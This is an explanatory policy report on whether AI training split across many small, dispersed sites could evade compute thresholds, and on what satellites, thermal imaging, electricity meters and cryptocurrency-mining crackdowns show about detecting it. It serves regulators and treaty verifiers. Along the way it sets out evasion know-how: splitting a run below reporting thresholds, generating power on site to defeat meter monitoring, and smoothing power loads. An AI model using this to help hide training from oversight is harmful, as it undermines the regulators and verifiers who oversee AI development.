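# Detecting distributed AI training runs: what regulators and treaty verifiers can see

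## What compute rules watch for and how a training run can be split

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, usually performed on thousands of specialised chips in one data centre. Some laws attach duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of this computing power, or "compute", and some proposals would cap training compute by international agreement. To enforce either kind of rule, a domestic regulator or a treaty's inspectors must be able to notice a large run that its developer has not reported. Distributed training, in which one organisation trains a single model across physically distant pools of computers, puts in doubt the usual assumption that a large run needs a large cluster of chips, which nobody can hide.

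FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a whole training run, while FLOP/s measures the speed of the hardware. Hardware speed is compared with that of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to the hardware tables in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* An installation ten times as fast counts as ten H100-equivalents, whatever chips it contains. One H100 at its full rated speed would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Ten thousand H100s would need twelve days, which is why developers build big clusters. Real runs take longer because they reach only part of the rated speed.

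### Why compute became the point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through its hardware, based on four properties of compute. Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a facility that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need.

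Splitting a run affects some of these properties more than others. A chip in a rented office is as countable as one in a data centre, and it came from the same few factories. Detectability is more affected because it depends on the cluster rather than the individual chip. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an easily detected cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. They warn in a footnote that training spread over many data centres might undermine detectability if it became more viable. Splitting also makes a run harder to quantify, because its operations are easy to add up only for someone who already knows which chips took part.

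A verifier looks for signatures, the observable traces that a training run leaves:

- Power draw: chips in training keep up a high, sustained load, which electricity suppliers already meter at the level of the facility.
- Heat: the electricity ends up as heat, which infrared imaging can pick up, and the cooling equipment is the feature that best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.
- Buildings and permits: a large facility needs land, construction and a grid connection, all of which show up in satellite images or public files.
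- Chip purchases: sales and ownership records tie hardware to a buyer.
- Cloud rental records: providers log chip types, chip-hours and network use in order to bill their customers, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as usable for monitoring today.
- Network traffic: sites that train one model together have to exchange data, so an observer may see how much flows and between which addresses.
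- People and public activity: staff can talk, job advertisements reveal plans, and open projects announce their own runs.

### From constant synchronisation to rare synchronisation

Large training runs have stayed in one place mainly because of how chips share the work. In data parallelism, the method easiest to spread over distance, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and receives its own portion of the training data. At each step, every group runs a batch of text through its copy and calculates the gradient, a list of how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change to predict that text better. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same result, which keeps the copies identical. For a large model, the gradient can be hundreds of gigabytes, and the groups exchange it every few seconds.

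Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, show how synchronising less often helps over a slow connection. In their example, a batch takes four seconds to process. If synchronisation, the exchange and averaging of updates, takes one more second, the chips are idle for a fifth of the time. Over the public internet, synchronisation might take 60 seconds, and the chips would then compute for only 6.25% of the time. If the groups of chips synchronise once every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes, they compute for more than 97% of the time. However, copies of the model that train separately for that long drift apart, and simply averaging them tends to produce a worse model.

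DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, was Google DeepMind's answer to the drift. As Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe it, training goes in rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains on its own portion of the data for a fixed number of steps, typically 500, without contacting the others. It uses an ordinary training procedure, the "inner" optimiser.
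3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. That difference, called the outer gradient, condenses all 500 steps into one update, and it is the only thing the site sends.
4. The sites' differences are averaged, and a second, "outer" optimiser applies the average to the shared model. This optimiser has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds.
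5. The updated model goes back to every site and the next round begins.

In practice, plain averaging performed poorly, and adding momentum to the outer optimiser fixed this. With eight sites, which the 2023 paper calls workers, and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional data-parallel training with the same compute and 500 times as much communication. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Increasing the number of local steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 worsened perplexity by only 2.9%. But the models were tiny, at 60 to 400 million parameters, so these results alone gave a regulator little reason to worry.

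Later methods cut the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and synchronises them in turn while training continues, so the connection carries a modest, steady flow instead of rare, very large bursts. Sites can also compress each update by sending an approximation, recording what it left out, and adding that remainder to the next update. Rahman cites a public run of a 72-billion-parameter model that compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. He says low-communication training could in theory work on less than 100 megabits a second, whereas links inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits a second or more.

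Earlier versions of DiLoCo made all sites keep in step, so one slow or broken site held up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) describes the current form, in which each site trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser waits only for a minimum number of sites (a quorum) to report, plus a short grace period for slower ones. It then merges one fragment of the model from the sites that are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more data. A site that drops out can rejoin later. On a model of 5 billion parameters, with no hardware failures, the method averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% for conventional training. With failures simulated at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, it spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for conventional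 training.

The models in that paper go up to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a companion announcement from Google DeepMind, reports a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It also gives a simulated comparison for eight data centres, in which the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. Google is interested in reliability and using spare capacity, and a 12-billion-parameter model is still small, so the results are good evidence about bandwidth but no evidence about whether outsiders would notice the sites. The method does remove some practical reasons for keeping a run in one uniform cluster, because it tolerates interruptions and mixes chips of different generations.

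Splitting a training run does not reduce the number of operations it needs. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change where the compute can be located but do not reduce how much of it a developer needs.

### One organisation or many contributors

Writers on AI policy often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably, but Kryś and colleagues propose distinguishing them by who is in charge. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work across several locations. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in multiple data centres undisclosed distances apart. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and no single owner is in control. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters trained over ordinary internet connections, using chips on different continents that synchronised once every 38 minutes.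 The distinction isn't absolute, because as of 2025 no decentralised project had eliminated central coordination, though several aimed to.

Decentralised and distributed training pose nearly opposite problems for a verifier. A decentralised project has to recruit contributors, so it can hardly be secret, but there may be nobody a regulator can order to stop. A distributed run has an obvious responsible party, if the regulator can find it, but that party can choose every site and bind every employee to silence. Concealment is therefore mostly a problem with distributed training.

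### Finding, linking and proving

People who ask whether a split run is "detectable" tend to run together three jobs that call for different evidence.

Even finding a site, which means learning that a particular place holds AI chips, is harder than knowing who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the search for hidden capacity as a separate problem from monitoring known chips. They draw on a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. The facilities Epoch had identified housed only 15% of the 20.2 million. That gap overstates how much is hidden, since Epoch set out to catalogue only large facilities and used public sources. A government with subpoenas or inspectors could do better.

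Linking means showing that separate sites belong to the same training run. A room with sixteen H100s might be running a hospital's image analysis or a company's chatbot, and an inspector who finds it learns nothing about the other rooms. Rahman notes that a regulator that has identified a site may still be unable to prove that it is part of a distributed operation. Proof requires evidence that connects the sites, such as common ownership, shared payments, traffic between the same addresses, or an employee who knows the whole arrangement, and a thermal camera can't provide that evidence.

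The verifier must then prove that the run broke a rule, and the proof required depends on how the rule is written. A cluster threshold obliges owners to register any installation above a certain size, so an unregistered site above that size is itself a violation and the verifier needs to prove nothing more. A training threshold or a compute cap applies to total compute, so each site may be lawful while the run is not. For example, a site of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest size that the strictest proposal so far would leave unregistered, performs about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year at full rated speed, one twentieth of the EU's figure. The verifier therefore has to add up compute across the sites it has already linked. It also has to show that the chips were training a model, and Ansari notes that it cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power readings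 alone.

The three jobs need not come in this order. A whistleblower might establish the violation before anyone has located a single site.

### The argument that splitting defeats the rules

Splitting a training run so that each piece stays below a reporting threshold is called compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit. The claim that it would succeed against a determined regulator depends on five premises.

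1. Small sites give no usable physical signature. Rahman holds that a cluster broken into pieces below the monitoring threshold would escape thermal and electrical detection. Koopmanschap and Barten agree on the direction: as sites shrink they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check.
2. Developers can scatter purchases and rentals until no single record looks large. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no publicly known owner, which leaves some room for this. The concentrated supply chain counts against it, at least for chips that manufacturers have yet to sell.
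3. The traffic between sites looks ordinary. Rahman thinks the evader has the advantage here, though he calls for more research. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and addresses might give a run away, provided that cloud providers share what they see.
4. The loss of efficiency is affordable, so that a developer who keeps every site small still ends up with a model worth having.
5. Some actor has both the motive and the means. Rahman assumes a well-resourced developer facing strict rules, and concedes that at present the extra cost makes the approach economically unattractive.

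The premises depend on one another. An inefficient run needs more chips for the same result, which means more purchases to spread out and probably more people who know about them. Rahman gives this as one reason a chip registry would work especially well against distributed training. A developer could use less hardware by training for longer, perhaps for two years instead of a few months, but that would give investigators and potential whistleblowers more time.

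## Power draw, heat and buildings

Compute structuring would be much harder if a small site stood out from the buildings around it. Analysts outside government already search for large data centres using satellite images and public records, and their results give a fair idea of what a verifier could see from a distance and how small a site would have to be to go unnoticed.

### How analysts find large data centres

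Most leads for Epoch AI's public catalogue of AI data centres come from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, according to the group's *Methodology*. For example, news reports placed new Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch's analysts then searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

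Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators and a grid substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The cooling equipment also indicates the site's power capacity, since it has to remove about as much heat as the chips use in electricity. Epoch AI's analysts count the units and fans, measure the fans, and convert the result into megawatts (MW) with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. On one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which the model converted to 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document lists almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of computing equipment and about 199,000 H100-equivalents.

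The method depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Permits provide some details that images miss. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may include the number of generators, the owner and blueprints. But not every local government puts its permits online, and the name on the form may not reveal who the owner is. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, gives the example of Meta operating as "Wildcat LLC". It adds that the United States has no public list of data centres waiting for a grid connection.

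Thermal images can show whether a building is in use. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, released one of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that was sharp enough (3.5 metres per pixel) to show cooling systems and substations at work. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat often reveals a site starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. These are a vendor's claims about sites whose locations were already known. The Rockdale operator was also mining bitcoin, so the heat was not evidence of AI.

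Even when a building is plainly a data centre, outsiders may struggle to establish what it does. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), a study of the sector's emissions, had to use public disclosures to separate AI facilities from others. It treats sites without an AI label as unknown rather than non-AI, because so few operators disclose anything, and it uses its model as a screen rather than a final classification.

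Epoch estimates that its catalogue covers 45% of the world's deployed AI compute as of November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. That is three times the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July, though the wide interval makes this comparison rough. The catalogue favours large sites and mostly covers the United States and data centres that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. It also has trouble with Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

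The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a more sceptical assessment of searching for unknown sites. It examines two known sites, one under construction in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and the other xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. At both, overhead images were a good check on companies' claims. The builder at Ajman announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial images showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permission for 15. According to the study, however, ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to discovering data centres, because even the buildings of a 50 or 100 MW site may look too generic. Smaller data centres often occupy existing commercial premises and may have no distinctive features.

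### Where satellite detection gives out

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided that nobody is hiding the site. They rate three methods at four sizes:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Satellite images | Aerial images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | works | works | works |
| 10,000 | works | works | partly works |
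| 1,000 | fails | partly works | partly works |
| 100 | fails | fails | fails |

If the owner is actively hiding the site, all three methods are expected to work only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and to fail at the smaller sizes.

The main reason for the drop is that smaller sites use different cooling equipment. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs that much cooling but fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

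The experimental evidence for the 10 MW figure is thinner. It comes from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. With only four misses and no test between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could as easily be 4 MW. They also don't say how many ordinary buildings the classifier flagged by mistake, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The facts about cooling equipment make 10 MW a sensible order of magnitude, but a treaty shouldn't treat it as a measured limit.

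The amount of compute that fits under 10 MW is also growing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites growth in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit speed, on 395 MW in late 2028. At that density, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A rule that relies on satellites would therefore miss installations with more and more compute unless detection improved.

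### Ten thousand chips at 625 addresses

Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip. An H100 alone draws at most 0.7 kW, and the rest of the server accounts for the difference. Ten thousand chips in one building would draw 13 MW, just above the size at which satellite detection is supposed to work. If the same chips were spread across 625 sites with 16 each, they would still draw 13 MW in total, but each site would draw only about 21 kW. Cooling would add to both figures. With the 40% overhead that Epoch AI assumes for operators other than the biggest cloud companies, each site would need about 29 kW.

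*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, compares the 0.7 kW draw of a single H100 to the average draw of an American home. That figure is probably a little low for a home, so 21 kW is the load of perhaps 20 to 30 homes. Such a load would be conspicuous in a single house but not in a convenience store with a wall of refrigerators, a restaurant kitchen or a small machine shop. The main difference is that the kitchen and the machine shop shut down at night, while a training run keeps drawing power.

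A search for such sites would produce a great many false alarms. There is no good count of premises that draw about 21 kW, but Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of mid-size commercial customers in the United States, among which a 100 kW load would not stand out, in the millions. One million is therefore a cautious assumption for the number of ordinary premises that resemble one of the 625 sites. Suppose a screening method correctly flags 99% of the real sites and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary premises:

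- Real sites flagged: 0.99 × 625 ≈ 619
- Ordinary premises flagged: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000
- Share of flagged premises that are real: 619 ÷ 10,619 ≈ 6%

Inspectors making fifty visits every working day would need about ten months to finish the list. With three million ordinary premises, the share of flagged premises that are real would fall to 2%. For half of them to be real, the method could wrongly flag only about one ordinary building in 1,600, and nobody has demonstrated accuracy close to that from outside a building this small. Searching for large sites is far easier. Estimates of the number of data centres worldwide above 10 MW run from 335 to 1,325, and a 1% error rate on the higher figure gives 13 false alarms. Smelters, paper mills and other heavy electricity users would add to that number, but an inspectorate could still visit them all.

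If 6% of the flagged premises are real sites, inspectors visiting them in random order would need about 17 visits on average to find one. That site would give them serial numbers, a lease and the name of whoever pays the electricity bill, which might lead to other sites. The developer therefore has to keep each of its 625 sites from giving the others away. However, this calculation assumes a screening method that nobody has shown to exist. It also leaves out the many companies that lawfully keep a couple of AI servers in a back room, which inspectors would find too.

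The number of fruitless inspections a government will tolerate is a political question. According to a War on the Rocks essay on the nuclear test-ban talks, seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides disagreed over how many on-site inspections to allow, and each side's number reflected how much uncertainty its government would accept. The treaty signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests. For AI, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite and infrared images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They also identify training spread over many small clusters as a challenge for those inspections.

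### What electricity meters could add

A utility, unlike a satellite, can see how a customer's load changes over the day. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, unlike chips in training. Koopmanschap and Barten list the other customers with flat loads: shops and warehouses with heavy refrigeration, telephone exchanges, factories whose processes never stop, and cryptocurrency mines, which some utilities have already had to look for. If checking night-time use removed nine of every ten candidates in the example above, a 1% error rate on the remaining 100,000 would give 1,000 false alarms alongside 619 real sites, which is a manageable list. However, the nine in ten is a guess, and the remaining premises would be the ones most like a small data centre.

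More frequent power readings might show what the chips are doing. In a large cluster, the chips compute and then pause to exchange results about once a second, and their power draw falls by around 30% during each pause. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to recognise training from this rhythm. The rhythm comes mostly from many chips pausing together. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, it changed a draw of 370 watts by only about 0.4%. With sixteen chips, the change falls somewhere between these two figures. An ordinary billing meter, which typically takes a reading every 15 minutes to an hour, would average out the rhythm. The study used synthetic data, and notes that a battery or other energy store can smooth the load. Operators may install one simply to protect the grid, so a smooth load doesn't show that they are hiding anything.

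Meters might also help link sites to the same training run. Under the original DiLoCo, the sites' loads could dip together at each synchronisation, every half-hour or so, and a utility that compared customers' loads might notice the pattern. This is an untested conjecture, and the later versions, which do not keep sites in step, would weaken the signal.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler use for meters at declared data centres. An inspector can work out how much power the listed chips should need and compare it with what the building draws. If the building draws much more, it may contain undeclared chips. The comparison is difficult if the building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers.

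A domestic regulator would need legal authority to demand a utility's meter readings, and screening a million businesses that nobody suspects is a bigger request than asking about one address. A foreign verifier would need the host government's cooperation or a right of access written into the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement, is fairly hopeful about access because electricity data is usually less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share. But utility records cover only the electricity that the utility supplies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an owner who generates power on site can defeat this kind of monitoring at any scale, and Scher and Thiergart observe that some naval reactors produce enough power for a very large hidden data centre.

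### Hiding one large site or scattering many

A state might prefer hiding a single large site to the trouble of training across hundreds of small ones. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme version, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would draw 150 to 200 MW and consist of 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 2 to 9 hectares.

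Once running, the underwater cluster would be very hard to see. The warming of the water above the pods is roughly the heat output divided by the product of the heat capacity of seawater, the speed of the current, the width of the cluster and the depth of water through which the heat mixes. For a 200 MW cluster 100 metres wide and a mixing depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the warming to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Currents in open coastal water are usually faster. In calm water such as a lake, the warming could reach 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a thermal satellite would have a better chance of detecting.

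Sound is slightly more promising. The transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local grid, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. At that range, the microphone would usually be inside the suspected state's territorial waters, where ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

Building the cluster would be much harder to conceal. Teague and colleagues count 14 to 17 countries that can build full-sized submarines. The pods require similar steelwork, which satellites can watch for at a small number of shipyards. Perhaps 20 to 30 of the world's approximately 60 cable-laying ships can lay the heavy power cable, and commercial ships carry transponders. Repairs would bring vessels back to the same spot. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and common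 faults in such clusters require someone to unplug a component or clean a fibre. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state would attempt this, at great cost, and that the cluster would more likely be detected during construction or maintenance than in operation.

Scattered sites avoid most of that exposure because they need no shipyard, cable or new building. Teague and colleagues consider even a large data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building easier to hide than an underwater one, because deliveries and staff movements would attract no attention. It might, however, be easier to detect once built. With 625 small sites, there would be even less to see at each one.

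Repairs would be easier too, but they would be spread across more sites. At the Llama 3 rate, 10,000 chips would have about five interruptions a day, or one at each site roughly every four months. The rate might be lower at small sites, because they lack the complex network of a big cluster, and staff could fix some faults remotely. For the rest, technicians would have to travel between hundreds of sites with keys and spare parts. Scattering the chips therefore leaves very little for satellites to detect, but it creates far more leases, electricity accounts and employees than a single site would.

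## Cryptocurrency mining as a test of finding dispersed computers

Several governments have spent years looking for banned or unlicensed cryptocurrency miners. Mining, like AI training, keeps power-hungry computers running day and night, and miners often work in buildings meant for something else. No government has publicly reported a search for an AI training run spread across small sites, so the mining searches are the best available evidence of which signatures lead investigators to such sites in practice.

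A Bitcoin mining machine only makes guesses. For each guess, it combines a batch of recent transactions with a trial number and runs them through a fixed calculation called the hash function. The first miner to get a result below a set target adds the batch, or block, to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new bitcoins. Faster guessing improves the chance of winning, and an idle machine earns nothing, so miners run at full power whenever electricity is cheap enough. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate, which analysts give for the whole network in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines its members' guesses and divides the winnings, so their machines stay in contact with the pool's servers.

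### China's ban and the return of its miners

In early 2020 China had 69.3% of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to a University of Cambridge estimate cited by Fortune (2021). *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that this share was already falling sharply before the June 2021 crackdown. That spring, the authorities ordered mines in Inner Mongolia and Qinghai to close and encouraged citizens to report illegal ones. In June every mine in Sichuan lost its electricity supply, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021).

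The authorities had little trouble with large mines. Inner Mongolia closed 45 projects in the first nine months of 2021, which in theory saved 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to a *Science and Technology Daily* article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. That is about 750 MW, or nearly 17 MW per project, and satellites are supposed to be able to find data centres smaller than that.

*Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that the world's hash rate fell to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, then recovered to 193.64 EH/s by late December as miners moved abroad. The centre locates miners by the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools, and the pools share this data as country totals. It recorded no mining in China in July and August, then 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the world total, in September.

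The centre doubts that anyone could have found or built so much covert capacity in a month. It thinks many Chinese miners had kept mining and hidden their location with foreign relay services, then switched to local ones once they felt safer. So for two months the best public map of mining showed no activity in a country that probably still had a large covert industry. The centre also says in its methodology that its partner pools covered only 32% to 38% of the network and that pools once based in China dominated the sample, so the sample may not be fully representative. It still considers the map a reasonable approximation.

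To find small sites, the communications authority of Jiangsu province looked for connections to mining pools in October 2021 and found 4,502 internet addresses, according to Forkast's *China's Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining*. Investigators can trace a pool connection to a location and then to an electricity account, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions.

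The Jiangsu miners used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 10.8 MW. That is close to the 13 MW of the earlier example, in which 10,000 H100s occupy 625 sites. But the Jiangsu load averaged only 2.4 kW per address, about a ninth of what each of those 625 sites would draw. It made up 0.01% of the province's electricity demand, too little for anyone to notice in the regional total. The miners were identified because their traffic went to mining pools. The volume of that traffic was too small to reveal them, at 136.77 megabits a second in all, or about 30 kilobits a second per address, which is less than an ordinary voice call.

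Some leads pointed to unintentional mining. Forkast reported that inspections of state-owned entities in neighbouring Zhejiang found 34 that had chosen to mine and 32 whose computers were mining because of malware. The inspectors stopped 68 machines.

The miners Jiangsu found had a combined hash rate of just over 0.01 EH/s, about one three-thousandth of the Cambridge estimate for China that September. The comparison is rough because Jiangsu was not a main mining province and its total mixed Bitcoin with other currencies. The Block reported that small operations, some in people's homes, were multiplying as the large mines closed.

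*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that China still has about 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the world's Bitcoin mining, five years after the ban. The estimate comes from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. If those machines use 20 joules per trillion guesses, a reasonable assumption for fairly modern equipment, they draw about 2.3 gigawatts. *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) reports that officials seem to have tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as operators kept quiet, and that some operators drew attention by boasting on social media. China's remaining hash rate therefore reflects weak enforcement as well as failures of detection, and there is no good way to separate the two. It does not show that the Chinese state cannot find 2.3 gigawatts of computers.

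### Iran's search for unlicensed machines

Iran licenses some miners and pursues the rest, mainly because they run on subsidised electricity in a country with frequent blackouts. In 2021 it had 50 licensed centres drawing 209 MW, while 85% of mining was unlicensed. Fortune reported that the government enlisted spies to find machines in places such as homes and mosques. Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000* reported that miners also used schools and local businesses because these sites had cheap or free power and provided good cover.

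Tavanir, Iran's state power company, said in 2021 that it had identified 5,380 unauthorised mining farms and seized 216,758 pieces of hardware, Forkast reported. That is an average of about 40 pieces per farm, but one site held 7,000 machines, the largest haul up to then, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Seizes 7,000 Cryptocurrency Computer Miners, Largest Haul to Date* (2021).

The searches also missed many machines. IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* put the load of the seized machines at 800 MW. A Tavanir official estimated that about 700,000 more were still running and drawing around 2,000 MW, according to Iran International. If both counts describe the same population, the authorities had found about one machine in four. The estimate of the remaining machines is uncertain because Tavanir may have an interest in blaming miners for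 power cuts. Later in 2025, an official put the load of unlicensed farms at more than 1,400 MW, according to ForkLog.

Most illegal miners, the same official said, pose as industrial facilities to get cheaper energy. A factory can plausibly draw a heavy, constant load, which makes it harder to identify computers from their electricity use. In Tehran province, inspectors closed 104 farms with 1,465 devices, some of them in underground tunnels. In June 2026, police seized 489 devices from workshops in Khuzestan, according to Monexus (2026).

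### Electricity theft in Malaysia

Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator follows the rules on registration and energy audits, The Standard notes. The authorities look for miners who steal electricity. Between 2020 and August 2025, the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), identified 13,827 premises where miners were doing this and put its losses at 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025).

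In a typical case from October 2022, officials raided five vacant premises around Kajang and seized 349 machines. The Energy Commission's *ST Seizes Bitcoin Machines Worth Over RM2 Million* (2022) says that illegal connections bypassed the meters. Bypassing a meter keeps a load off the bill, but the utility can still find signs of it by comparing the electricity it sends into a district with the amount it bills there. TNB has since turned to smart meters and a database of suspect owners and tenants.

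Malaysian officials also use drones to look for unusual heat and handheld sensors to detect abnormal power use. Some investigations began when neighbours complained of strange birdsong, which was a recording meant to cover the noise of the mining machines (Ngo, 2025, *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity*).

Finding nearly 14,000 premises has not ended the problem. TNB's losses averaged about 800 million ringgit a year over the period. In May 2026 a deputy minister still put them at 700 million a year and said miners were now operating in residential areas too (Malay Mail, 2026). The figures exclude miners who paid for their electricity, because TNB wasn't looking for them.

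### The American survey

On 24 January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, requested emergency approval for a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency mining facilities. The Texas Blockchain Council and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued on 22 February, and the two sides settled on 1 March, according to Baker McKenzie (2024). The survey produced no count of sites because the EIA dropped it and promised to destroy all the data it had received, as reported in Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle*.

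The dispute was largely about procedure. The emergency route let the EIA skip the usual public consultation, and the agency can still propose an ordinary survey. Fortune (2024) quoted the EIA as hoping to work with mining companies to get a clear picture of their energy use. Such a survey depends on truthful answers and would not have found miners who were hiding. The case is still a warning for compute reporting rules, because the government chose the wrong legal instrument and lost its data on large, lawful businesses within six weeks.

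### What gave the sites away

The sites that governments found cover a wide range of sizes. The Iranian figures imply roughly 3 kW per machine, which gives an approximate load wherever officials reported only a number of machines:

| Search | Sites found | Average load per site |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia, 2021 | 45 projects | 17 MW |
| Kajang, Malaysia, 2022 | 5 premises | 210 kW |
| Iran, 2021 | 5,380 farms | 120 kW |
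| Tehran province, 2025 | 104 farms | 42 kW |
| Jiangsu, 2021 | 4,502 internet addresses | 2.4 kW |

A site with 16 H100s draws about 21 kW before cooling, which puts it between the last two rows. Governments have therefore found computers at that scale, and in large numbers. That is better than the satellite evidence alone would suggest, but nearly all of these discoveries depended on clues that a careful AI developer need not leave.

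Stolen or subsidised electricity is the most common of these clues. In Malaysia it was the offence itself, in Iran it was the reason for the search, and in Jiangsu it probably explains why so many miners were inside public institutions. It also gave the utility a financial reason to look. A developer who pays the normal commercial rate removes both the clue and that reason, and can easily afford to do so. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 that draws 1.3 kW with its share of the server costs about $1,100 a year to run, while the chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. Miners have much less room to pay more for power. Philpot reports that many are at or below breakeven, depending on the price of their power and the efficiency of their machines.

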